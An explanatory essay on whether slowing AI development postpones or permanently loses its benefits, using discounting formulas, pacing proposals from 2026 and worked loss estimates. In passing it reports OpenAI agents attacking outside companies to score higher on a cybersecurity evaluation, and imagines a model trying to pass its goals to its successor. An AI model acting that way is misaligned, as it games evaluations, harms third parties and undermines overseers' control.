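# Whether slowing AI postpones its benefits or permanently forgoes them

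## What is in dispute and how benefits over time are compared

A slowdown in AI development is any measure that makes AI systems improve more slowly than they otherwise would, such as a waiting period between models, a cap on the computing power used for training, or a halt to all work on more capable systems. Its supporters mostly want time to make AI safer. The drawback is that the benefits of better systems, in medicine for instance, arrive later, in smaller amounts, or never. People who have thought about this for years disagree on whether that drawback is small or ruinous, and much of the disagreement comes from what they assume about the years after the slowdown ends.

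Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist, argued against delay in June 2026, in remarks that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted. Talk of a pause makes Krier think of "the enormous cumulative value that would get lost over time", the poverty that would persist and the deaths that earlier medical advances would have prevented. Krier was responding to economist Matt Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026), which values one year of slightly faster US growth at about $1.2 trillion. If a small, brief gain is worth that much, a brief loss should cost a comparable amount. Krier accepts that a delay might be right in some circumstances, but wants strong evidence first.

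By contrast, Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, considers the risk of a halt lasting for an extremely long time low in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She compares someone who fears a permanent halt to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, for fear of never getting warm again. She reasons that if AI is so valuable, people will not forget about it, and a later society can restart the work. Her analogy is not evidence about halted technologies, and she says she may be missing something. The campaign group PauseAI supports a pause but grants, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, that pausing too early might deprive people of some of AI's benefits.

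Both sides can be right, because they have different delays in mind. If a year's halt leaves the world slightly poorer in every later year, the losses add up as Krier fears, even if nobody would notice them in any single year. The losses end if developers catch up soon after they resume. In that case people have mostly just waited, though some die before the benefits arrive. John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025) that the big AI risk might be slowed progress and the human welfare lost as a result.

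Other opponents of a pause expect something worse than a lasting gap. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that investment drives much of the present progress in AI and that investors are easily scared off. A pause would then probably bring an "AI winter", in which money leaves the field and AI advances only through Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer hardware. Wolajacy expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would then never come, although continued hardware improvement by itself suggests a very long wait more than a permanent loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration to halt AI development, still seem to favour building superintelligence after some very long delay, though a halt might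 not end as they intend.

Regulators and AI companies now face the question in practice. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing that incident and the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. By November he was outlining legislation with speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still rejected a pause. The delays under discussion range from days to many years. Anthropic has promised to keep each new frontier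 model out of research on its successors for 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds hopelessly inadequate. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers many years necessary. A legislator choosing within that range needs some idea of what would be lost with each further year of delay.

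### The benefit stream and the default path

A benefit stream is the extra welfare AI brings each year, compared with a world without the AI in question. Welfare includes income, health, free time and whatever else makes lives go better. The default path is the course the benefit stream would take with no slowdown. The loss from a slowdown is the gap between the default path and the path with the slowdown, added up over the years.

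People easily lose sight of that comparison and compare the future with the present instead. Amodei promises that under a slower pace "progress will still seem fast", and he may well be right. Someone comparing 2030 with 2026 could then see that people were better off and conclude that no benefits had been lost to the slowdown. Similarly, a worker who expected a 5 percent raise and gets 2 percent earns more than before, but still falls short of the expected pay by 3 percent of the old salary.

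It is equally wrong to count everything AI will ever do as a loss from a slowdown. Existing models can stay in use while frontier development is halted. In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026) pleads with researchers to halt frontier work, partly on the ground that the benefits of today's models are only beginning to spread. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) imagines a halt to large training runs during which companies could still adjust existing models with small amounts of further training, improve the software around them and reorganise work to use them. The loss from a slowdown is the difference between the benefits with and without it, so benefits that appear in both cases cancel out. Guthmann had seen no great analysis of how large this loss is per unit of time.

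Nobody can observe the default path once a slowdown has replaced it, so analysts have to forecast it, and their forecasts differ widely. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report that Amodei has said AI could push economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. They think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

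Suppose that income would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. After ten years it would be 22 percent higher than today. If AI raised growth to 4.5 percent, income would be 55 percent higher, so AI would add about 33 percent of today's income in that tenth year. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, income would be 159 percent higher, and AI would add about 137 percent of today's income. An analyst who believes the faster forecast would therefore estimate the benefit at stake in that year to be about four times as large, before making any assumption about the slowdown.

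The slowed path may bring greater benefits than the default path at some dates. Beren (2026), in *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause*, argues that in an all-out race towards recursive self-improvement, the leading labs would outbid everyone else for computing power, leaving little for other uses. Pausing only that race could free money and computing power for specialised systems in biology or materials science, so benefits might rise at first and only later fall below the default path. Much of this is guesswork. Beren supposes that spending a frontier model's whole budget on biology would improve its abilities there by a factor of 10 to 100, but cites no experiment. Beren also concedes that such a narrow pause would be hard to enforce. But if the argument holds even in part, the slowed path can be ahead at some dates and behind at others, and a single figure for "benefits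 lost per year" will mislead.

### Present value

Benefits that arrive in different years need a common measure before anyone can add them up. Discounting provides one by giving later benefits less weight. The discount rate, written r, is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. A benefit of B units that arrives in t years has a present value of

B / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3 percent, 100 units due in ten years are worth 100 / 1.03^10 now, or about 74. Similarly, 74 dollars in an account that pays 3 percent grow to about 100 dollars in ten years. The funder Coefficient Giving uses this idea to value faster progress. It imagines yearly cash payments that people would find as good as the extra progress, then calculates how much money, set aside today at market interest, would fund those payments.

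For a whole benefit stream the analyst discounts each year's benefit separately and adds the results:

W = B₁ / (1 + r) + B₂ / (1 + r)² + B₃ / (1 + r)³ + …

W is the present value of the stream. The loss from a slowdown is W on the default path minus W with the slowdown. The choice of r matters little for near-term benefits but a great deal for distant ones, as the present value of 100 units at three rates shows.

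| Years until the benefit arrives | r = 1% | r = 3% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 74 | 61 |
| 50 | 61 | 23 | 9 |
| 100 | 37 | 5 | 1 |

If a slowdown moves the 100 units from year ten to year eleven, their present value at a 3 percent discount rate drops from 74.4 to 72.2, a loss of about 2 units. If the slowdown cancels them, the loss is the full 74. Two analysts can thus agree on the size of the benefit, its original date and the discount rate, yet their estimates of the loss can differ by a factor of more than thirty because one assumes postponement and the other cancellation.

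### What can happen to benefits after a slowdown

In a catch-up, benefits return after the slowdown to the level they would have reached by that date without it. For example, a pupil who misses a week of school with flu might borrow a friend's notes and know as much as the rest of the class by the end of the month. The missed week is still a loss, but it doesn't affect what the pupil knows from then on.

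In a shift, every later benefit arrives late by the length of the delay, but the stream of benefits is otherwise unchanged. For example, a train that leaves an hour late and then runs at its normal speed reaches every station an hour late.

With a level loss, benefits stay permanently below the default path by a fixed amount or share. For example, someone who loses a year of schooling may earn, say, 5 percent less in every year of their working life. Krier assumes a loss of this type. Clancy compares a year of faster growth to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. A level loss is like a runner who stumbles, returns to the old pace and stays behind.

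A growth loss is more serious because it permanently slows the growth of benefits, so the gap keeps widening. If a bank permanently cuts the interest on a savings account from 5 to 4 percent, a $1,000 deposit will be worth $149 less after ten years and $1,079 less after thirty.

Forgoing benefits permanently means that they never arrive. This can happen without anyone deciding to give them up. For example, a town might postpone a bridge, spend the money on something else and never return to the plan.

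How much the losses in these cases differ depends on the numbers as well as the type of case. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a stream of 100 units of benefit a year for thirty years, starting a year from now, has a present value of about 1,960. If a slowdown wipes out the first year's benefits and a complete catch-up follows, the loss is 97. If it instead reduces benefits by 5 percent in each of the thirty years, which people would hardly notice in any given year, the loss is 98. The loss would be about twenty times as large if the entire stream disappeared.

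### The choices an estimate requires

Early choices decide how much the later ones matter. After a quick catch-up all the losses lie in the near future, where the discount rate makes little difference. After a growth loss the largest gaps lie decades ahead, and the discount rate and the last year counted settle most of the answer. It is therefore sensible to make the choices in this order:

1. Which benefits the slowdown delays, and by how long. A ban on one kind of research may leave most uses of AI untouched.
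2. How benefits behave once the slowdown is over: catch-up, shift, level loss, growth loss or permanent forgoing.
3. The horizon, which is the last date whose benefits the analyst counts. If the stream starts a year late, the analyst also has to decide whether it ends a year late.
4. The discount rate, and how much extra wealth is worth to people who may already be much richer than anyone today. Part of the discount rate may be pure time preference, which means caring less about welfare only because it comes later.
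5. Whose benefits count. A person-affecting view considers only people who exist now or who will exist whatever is chosen, and some of them will die during a delay.
6. Whether past delays and halts in other technologies support the assumption about what happens afterwards.
7. How much risk the slowdown removes, and whether that is worth the cost.

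## Identify which benefits a slowdown delays, and by how long

A policy can slow four activities: training stronger models, releasing finished models to customers, deploying AI in the economy, and using AI to do AI research. A law may slow one of them without slowing the others.

A limit on training delays only the benefits that need abilities no existing model has. A hospital that already uses a model to draft discharge letters can carry on, and other hospitals can start. If regulators hold back the release of a finished model, customers wait for benefits it could already provide. A restriction on deployment can take away benefits people already have. For example, a ban on AI-drafted medical letters would stop the hospital from using even an old model to write them. A limit on using AI for AI research doesn't affect customers at first, because they can still use the newest model. But its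 developer can't use it to build the next one, so customers get the next model's benefits later.

### What the proposals of 2026 delay

In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei's plan would make a company with a much more capable new model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule would not stop the company from selling the model in the meantime. But another of Amodei's principles would let the government block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Customers would go without a finished model for as long as officials blocked its release. An estimate of how long Amodei's plan would delay AI's benefits therefore has to state which of these powers the government uses.

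*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the research group for which Lifland writes, offers four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep for internal use. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Frontier training would stop, but customers would have more computing power available than before. Engineers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run, which the group considers a weakness of the pause but which counts as a gain when adding up benefits.

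The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a related rule, a cap on the share that goes to capability research. In its hypothetical example, a company that cuts this research raises the share of compute serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. A slowdown of this kind could increase the benefits of existing models while delaying those of future ones. The benefits of existing models would probably grow by less than the compute serving customers, because customers tend to do their most valuable tasks first. In a model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), taking compute for safety research from capability research delays new capabilities,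 but taking it from customers does not.

Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. AI Futures Project expects that the public would then often get a model before its developer could use it for research. As elifland and romeo (2026) point out in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a lag can apply only inside the company or to outside users as well, so the wording of the rule matters. Compared with minimum compute shares, a lag allows faster progress at first and slows it more once models are very capable. So benefits that need only somewhat better models would arrive earlier under a lag than under compute shares, and benefits that need far better models would arrive later.

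The last option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk each company poses, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1 percent a month. This rule doesn't set how long a delay lasts. A company with strong evidence of safety could move ahead, while one that caught its model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor might have to withdraw the model and wait, which would take away benefits its users already had.

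In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also don't specify how long the delay would last. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not specify the first limit or who would check compliance. If the first limit is well above current models, it delays nothing for now. If nobody ever develops adequate safeguards, the benefits of superintelligence never arrive, which Altman and Brockman say they would prefer to losing human control. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control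 of the future*, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, so an analyst has to assume how long it would last. Its effect on existing models would depend partly on how it was enforced. AI Futures Project warns that if countries agreed to pause without preparation, each might temporarily have to shut down most of its GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. People would then lose many of the benefits they now have. With preparation, countries might instead modify the chips to run existing models but not train new ones.

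### How late new capabilities arrive

The delay a slowdown rule causes can differ widely from the length of time it specifies. Researchers have estimated how much later AI would reach various milestones under some such rules.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI can fully automate AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
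| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | AI has dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capability research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

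Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait for every new model would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each late model also makes its successors late. It is still fairly short because researchers can keep working with the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind. The six-week delay matters even less, since it affects a single training run and other research continues.

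Gould and Bostock, like Lifland, use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI will speed up AI research, so their agreement with him adds little evidence that the model is right. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. For the 60- to 90-day wait, he assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to models, which he considers generous. Larsen and Dean call their figure rough.

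The number of countries a rule covers also limits how much delay it can cause. AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States alone stopped, so US rules alone could probably cause no more than about a year of delay. An international agreement could cause a delay of years and potentially decades.

The benefits would come later than these dates, once offices use an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work and patients can take the drugs it designs.

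### How waiting absorbs delay

A delay in AI need not delay the final benefit equally if the benefit also has to wait for something else. Suppose that an AI model finds a promising drug at date A and that a clinical trial has room for it at date R. The trial begins on the later of the two dates. If a slowdown makes the discovery d months late, the trial starts late by

max(A + d, R) − max(A, R)

months. If the drug would have spent nine months waiting for a trial anyway, a six-month delay in discovery makes no difference, and a twelve-month delay makes the drug three months late. In the same way, someone who leaves home ten minutes late still catches the train if they would otherwise have spent a quarter of an hour on the platform.

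Long clinical trials do not by themselves reduce the delay that an AI slowdown causes in medicine. If every promising drug goes straight into a six-year trial, a drug discovered a year late reaches patients a year late. The delay to patients can be shorter than the delay in discovery only if the drug would otherwise have waited in a queue for its trial.

Because companies adopt AI slowly, a pause on frontier training may also delay some benefits by less than the length of the pause. Companies could use the time to reorganise their work around existing models, as Guthmann imagines, and might then adopt the next model faster. But a company that cannot begin to reorganise until it has the new model would get the benefits later by the full length of the pause.

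AI can also lengthen the queues for testing and checking. If it speeds up only the early stages of research, those later stages become the bottleneck, and a laboratory may collect hypotheses faster than it can test them.

If many hypotheses are waiting to be tested, laboratories could keep working through them for a while even if AI stopped improving. But the length of a backlog isn't enough to work out how many months a hypothesis waits. A backlog may also grow because AI makes it easy to come up with weak hypotheses that nobody should test. Better AI might have picked out the most promising ones, so a slowdown could delay benefits even while every laboratory stays busy.

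The gains can shrink at later stages in software too. If, for example, AI doubled the amount of code programmers write but raised the number of releases by only 20 percent, much of the extra code would not lead to additional releases, and use of the software might grow even less.

An analyst who values AI by the amount of code it helps produce would then probably overstate how much software users lose from a slowdown. But the 100 and 20 percent figures measure amounts of work rather than time, so they don't imply that only a fifth of any delay reaches users. A useful release that depends on a model delayed by a year could itself arrive a full year late. Counting releases also misses differences in quality between them and improvements within each one.

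### When the full delay reaches users

Today's queues may not last if AI also speeds up the later stages. Suppose stronger models would clear the backlog by helping to run clinical trials, check software or operate laboratories. A slowdown then delays both the new drug and the AI that would have cleared the queue in front of it. In the formula, R is delayed along with A. If both are delayed by twelve months, the trial starts twelve months later. The benefit can therefore arrive a full year late even in a field with long queues today.

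How likely this is depends on how quickly advanced AI would change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the disagreement about AI policy stems from differing views on this speed. She thinks many people who worry little about AI risk expect human-level AI soon but expect it to take a long time to transform the world. To make the disagreement concrete, she supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

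If a year with AI brings only slightly more than one year of progress at the old pace, experiments and construction are probably holding progress back, and part of a delay in AI may not delay the benefits, because they would have to wait for those stages anyway. If it brings ten years of progress, those stages have sped up greatly too. A one-year slowdown would then still postpone the benefits by one year, but during that year the world would go without ten years' worth of progress at the old pace.

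Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which would require much faster testing and approval as well as faster discovery. But his *Policy on the AI Exponential* also compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If regulators stay that slow, some benefits will still have to wait for approval even when AI is much better. Experience with existing tools can't settle whether much stronger ones would speed up testing and approval. It seems sensible to estimate the delay separately for each kind of benefit and, where the stages after discovery might speed up, to make one estimate assuming they do and another assuming they don't.

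### From a year's pause to the benefits lost

Suppose existing AI models provide 100 units of benefit a year and a stronger model would arrive in January 2028. A one-year pause on frontier training delays the stronger model until January 2029, while existing models stay in use. All these numbers are invented.

The stronger model would provide another 30 units of benefit a year through better software, starting as soon as it arrives. Users need only the model to get these benefits, so a twelve-month delay in its arrival delays the software benefits by twelve months.

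The model would also take six months to find a drug that provides 30 units a year. Without a pause, the drug is ready for testing in July 2028, waits nine months behind other drugs, and enters a trial in April 2029. Testing and approval take six years, so patients get it in April 2035. With the pause, the drug is ready for testing in July 2029. The trial sites have cleared their queue by April 2029 and have been idle since, so the trial can start at once. Patients get the drug in July 2035, only three months later than without the pause.

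If the benefits are otherwise unchanged and the count ends on the same date in both cases, the loss before discounting is

30 × 12/12 + 30 × 3/12 = 37.5 units.

An analyst who assumed that the pause delayed every benefit of the stronger model by a year would get 60 units. That figure would be right if AI would otherwise have cleared the queue. If the stronger model let trials begin at once and finish in four years, patients would get the drug in July 2032 without the pause and in July 2033 with it.

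It is a worse mistake to count a year of all AI's benefits as lost, because people still receive the 100 units from existing models during the pause. Including those units gives a loss of 160, more than four times the original estimate. People might even receive more from existing models during the pause if companies moved compute from training to serving customers. If existing models then provided 110 units that year, the loss would fall to 27.5.

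The loss would also include existing benefits if countries enforced the pause by shutting down most of their GPUs. If existing models then provided only 20 units that year, people would lose a further 80 units, for a total of 117.5.

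## Choose how benefits behave after the slowdown

Using the same hypothetical stream of benefits in every case shows how much the results depend on what benefits do after a slowdown, because only that assumption changes.

### What each case costs

The formulas are simplest if benefits flow continuously instead of arriving once a year. A benefit t years away then has a weight of exp(−rt) instead of 1 / (1 + r)^t. At a discount rate r of 5 percent, the weight after one year is 0.951 with continuous benefits and 0.952 with yearly ones, so the change hardly affects the results.

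In a shift of D years, a benefit that was due in t years arrives in t + D years. Its weight becomes exp(−r(t + D)), which is the old weight times exp(−rD). That factor is the same for every benefit, so the whole stream is now worth W × exp(−rD), and the loss is

W(1 − exp(−rD)), or about rDW if the delay is short.

At a 5 percent discount rate, a one-year shift costs about 5 percent of everything the stream is worth.

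A level loss that lowers benefits by a share k at every date costs kW, and permanent forgoing costs W. Catch-up has no such shortcut, so the analyst adds up the discounted gaps between the two paths until they meet. For a growth loss, the analyst has to work out what the slower stream is worth. A stream that starts at B units a year and grows at a rate g forever has a present value of

W = B / (r − g)

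as long as r is greater than g.

Suppose AI would bring 100 units of benefit a year, starting now and growing by 2 percent a year forever. At a discount rate of 5 percent, W is 100 / (0.05 − 0.02), or 3,333. Now suppose a slowdown eliminates the first year's benefits.

| What happens after the first year | Loss |
|---|---|
| Full catch-up | 98.5 |
| Shift | 162.6 |
| Catch-up to a level 5 percent lower for good | 260 |
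| Shift, then growth of 1.9 instead of 2 percent | 265 |
| The benefits never come | 3,333 |

With a full catch-up, people lose only the first year's benefits, worth slightly less than 100 units today because discounting over the year outweighs growth. With a shift, they lose 3,333 × (1 − exp(−0.05)), or 162.6. If benefits return only to a level 5 percent below the default path, people lose the first year and then 5 percent of the remaining 3,235, or another 162. In the growth-loss case, the slower stream is worth 100 / (0.05 − 0.019), or 3,226, on the day it starts. Because it starts a year late, its present value is 3,068, which is 265 less than the default path's 3,333.

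Lowering growth by a tenth of a percentage point therefore adds 102 units to the loss from the shift, more than the entire first year's benefits. Yet people would barely notice the difference, since benefits would be 1 percent lower than after a shift alone ten years after the stream starts, and 5 percent lower after fifty years. Statistics from the first decade after a pause could hardly show whether it had also slowed growth or only shifted the benefits.

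The loss of 3,333 is so much larger than the others that even a small chance of it matters. Suppose a planned one-year pause has a 5 percent chance of never ending and otherwise causes a shift. The expected loss is 0.95 × 162.6 + 0.05 × 3,333, or 321, about double the loss from the shift alone. Grace considers an extremely long halt unlikely and wolajacy expects an AI winter, so they disagree about something that could cause a larger loss than the planned delay itself.

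### When "postponed" and "lost" describe the same path

A flat stream of benefits worth 100 units a year forever has a present value of 2,000 at a 5 percent discount rate. If a slowdown wipes out the first year's benefits and a full catch-up follows, the loss is 97.5. If the whole stream starts a year late, the shift formula gives a loss of 2,000 × (1 − exp(−0.05)), which is also 97.5. The two paths are identical because a flat stream is at its full height as soon as it starts.

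An analyst can describe the 97.5 units as a year's missing benefits or as the loss from waiting a year for the entire stream. Adding the two would count the same loss twice, as if a landlord whose flat stood empty for a month claimed from the insurer both the month's rent and a month's return on the flat's value.

If the stream is growing, a shift costs more than the first year's benefits. On the default path, benefits at time t are 100 × exp(0.02t). After a one-year shift they are 100 × exp(0.02(t − 1)), which is exp(−0.02), or 0.98, times as much. So from the second year on, a stream that is a year late is also 2 percent lower at every date. In general, a shift of D years lowers benefits that grow at rate g by the share

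k = 1 − exp(−gD), or about gD.

The missing first year accounts for 98.5 of the 162.6 units, and the 2 percent gap in every later year accounts for the other 64.1. A permanent gap can also be restated as a delay. If benefits that grow by 2 percent a year stay 5 percent lower for good, each level arrives about two and a half years late.

A supporter and an opponent of a pause can therefore truthfully describe the same future in different ways. The supporter can say that people in 2101 will have what they would otherwise have had in 2100, while the opponent can say that AI's benefits will be 2 percent smaller for every future generation.

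Climate economists have already had this argument. Azar and Schneider described the cost of cutting emissions as a delay of a few years in rising welfare, and favoured stricter climate policy. Gerlagh and Papyrakis (2003) replied in *Are the economic costs of (non-)stabilising the atmosphere prohibitive?* that most studies also put the cost of climate change itself at a small share of future welfare, so the same argument could be used against stricter policy. Anyone who describes the cost of slowing AI as a short delay should describe the harm that slowing prevents in the same terms before comparing the two.

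The conversion also works for faster progress. In the interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, Clancy supposes that better funding decisions speed up science by 10 percent, which after ten years might put people a year ahead of where they would have been. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers the reverse of a shift, a burst that leaves all kinds of progress a year ahead.

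The faster benefits grow, the poorer a year's delay leaves people. A stream of benefits that is a year late is nearly 10 percent lower if growth is 10 percent a year, compared with 2 percent lower if growth is 2 percent. If growth levels off, the gap closes even without a later speed-up. Suppose that each year a new treatment reaches a fifth of the patients who still lack it. If it arrives a year late, coverage is 20 percentage points behind after the first year, under 3 points behind after ten years and about 0.3 points behind after twenty. Each level of coverage still comes a year late, but nearly everyone eventually has the treatment either way.

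The loss also depends on whether people are already receiving benefits when the slowdown begins. The figure of 162.6 units is based on people getting nothing in the first year. If they keep getting 100 units a year and only the growth stops for a year, they lose about 65 units, nearly all of it after the first year. Many AI benefits would continue in this way, because people can keep using existing models. The words "postponed" and "lost" don't distinguish these cases, so an analyst also needs to specify how benefits change in later years.

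### Why benefits might catch up

Benefits could catch up because much of what AI development needs keeps growing during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and is 18 months of full-speed work away from AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company's compute doubles every six months whether or not it pauses. Quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so a company that pauses for a year resumes at twice the speed at which it stopped.

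Suppose the company would have reached some milestone in month t without a pause. It pauses in month z for d months and reaches the milestone in month s instead. In Gan's scenario,

2^(s/12) = 2^(t/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1).

The last term stands for the research the company missed and has to make up. For a 12-month pause at the start, that term is 1, and the final milestone arrives in month 23.2 instead of month 18, about five months late. The first milestone after the pause comes a full year late, but the missed research is a smaller share of the total needed for each later milestone, so the delay shrinks. If the pause starts in month 12, the company has less time to recover and finishes about nine months late.

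The same happens if a company slows its research without stopping. In Gan's model of compute allocation, halving the share of compute used for capability research delays the final milestone by 4.1 months. Without compute growth, the delay would be 7.5 months. Once the slowed company and the full-speed company have both reached it, they offer customers the same services, and the loss stops growing.

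*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to countries. At the start of a pause, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have much more compute. This is a problem for a treaty because the other side has less time to react. It also suggests, for someone estimating lost benefits, that work resumed after a long pause could go quickly.

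All these results assume that compute grows regardless of the rules. That seems reasonable for a short pause, because companies order much of their compute well in advance and the chips would keep arriving. Gan accepts that a company with no use for its compute would eventually build less. If the pause lasted many years, investors might leave, as wolajacy fears. If compute also stood still during the pause, the company would reach every later milestone later by the full length of the pause, which is a shift.

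A government or company could also choose a shift. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can spend the rest on safety research or serving customers. A regulator might well prefer that to a catch-up, because catching up means going through the most dangerous stages of development faster than planned. Gan warns that rushing after a pause could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. So an analyst who assumes both a quick catch-up and a careful restart should check that one policy can deliver both.

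Research outside the AI companies can also help the benefits catch up. Suppose biologists spend a year-long pause collecting measurements that the next model would need anyway. When the model arrives, they can put it to use at once, whereas without the pause they would have had to finish collecting the data first. But this works only for research that doesn't depend on the delayed model. If the biologists needed the model to decide what to measure, they would start a year late as well.

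### Why a gap might last

People may permanently lose some of the benefits they miss during a slowdown. Engineers who take other jobs during a pause take their experience with them, and whoever restarts the work has to relearn much of it. Businesses also miss what they would have learned by using new systems. If AI then improves at its usual rate from a lower starting point, the result is a level loss, a gap that remains even though the rate of improvement has recovered.

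Clancy applies this kind of reasoning to a gain. He supposes that growth in US income per person rises from its long-run average of 2 percent to 2.1 percent for one year, then returns to 2 percent. Because new technologies build on older ones, he expects income to stay 0.1 percent higher than it would have been. Income is about $90,000 per person, so the gain is $90 a year. The average American is about 40, so Clancy counts the $90 for 25 years, until retirement at 65. For 340 million Americans, the total is $765 billion.

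Clancy adds a health benefit. US life expectancy has tended to rise by about 0.1 years annually, so one year of 5 percent faster progress would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. He values a year of life at $282,000, the lowest of the US health department's estimates. The extra days are worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion in all. The two parts total about $1.2 trillion.

Clancy notes that this calculation leaves out discounting, population change and people not yet born. It also keeps the gain at $90 a year, although 0.1 percent of a growing income would grow too. He built a fuller model to address these shortcuts, and it also gives $1.2 trillion under its default settings. The version used in Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) tracks incomes and lifespans for 300 years, with and without the faster growth. The agreement between the two figures supports the arithmetic,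 but both calculations assume that the gain lasts.

Krier's argument against a pause depends on the same assumption. The step from a gain to a loss is fair in principle. If a pause lowered growth by 0.1 percentage points for a year and the economy never made up the difference, Clancy's method would give a loss of about $1.2 trillion for the United States alone.

But the loss depends heavily on whether income later catches up. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause lowered US growth by half a percentage point for one year. Income would then be $450 per person lower, or $153 billion a year in total. If that gap lasted for Clancy's 25 years, the loss would add up to $3.8 trillion. If income caught up after three years, the loss would be about $460 billion, an eighth as much. Clancy's estimate can't show which case applies to AI, because he assumes a lasting gain.

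Clancy notes in a text accompanying the calculator that the underlying model can treat a boost as either durable or temporary. He considers even modest boosts worth a lot under any reasonable assumptions. The same may be true of losses from a pause, since $460 billion is still a large sum. But a large loss is not enough to support Krier's argument, because a pause might also prevent a disaster, and a factor of eight in the cost could decide whether it is worthwhile.

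The size of the initial dip is uncertain as well. Clancy's figure of 0.1 percentage points is for a small change in all technological progress, and a pause on frontier training could reduce growth by more or less than that. If AI would otherwise raise growth to 4.5 percent, as in the slower forecast discussed earlier, and a pause removed that entire boost for a year, the dip would be 2.5 percentage points. The income part of a permanent loss would then be about $19 trillion. A pause that left existing models in use would probably remove only part of the boost, because companies would still find new uses for them.

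A pause can also affect some benefits for longer than others. In the model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a pause in science doesn't change the long-run rates at which income grows and mortality falls. But mortality falls more slowly for a while, so it is higher at every later date than it would have been without the pause. With the same birth rate and a higher death rate, the population permanently grows more slowly. This is one reason the health benefits of science are about 2.5 times as large as the income benefits in one of the model's scenarios. An analyst who assumes that all of AI's benefits behave the same way after a slowdown could easily miss an effect like this.

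### A pause followed by slower growth

In 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modeled an AI pause, partly to protect his own investments. In his main scenario, an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. During those two years, AI improves at a fifth of its normal speed and companies cut their spending on training by 90 percent. From then until the model ends in 2040, regulation allows only half the progress there would be without it.

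From his revenue figures, we can separate the delay from the slower growth that follows. If the pause only delayed revenue by two years, each year's revenue would equal the no-pause revenue from two years earlier.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | Pure two-year shift | McCluskey's path with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2035 | $32.4 trillion | $14.3 trillion | $7.4 trillion |
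| 2040 | $200.6 trillion | $100.9 trillion | $26.0 trillion |

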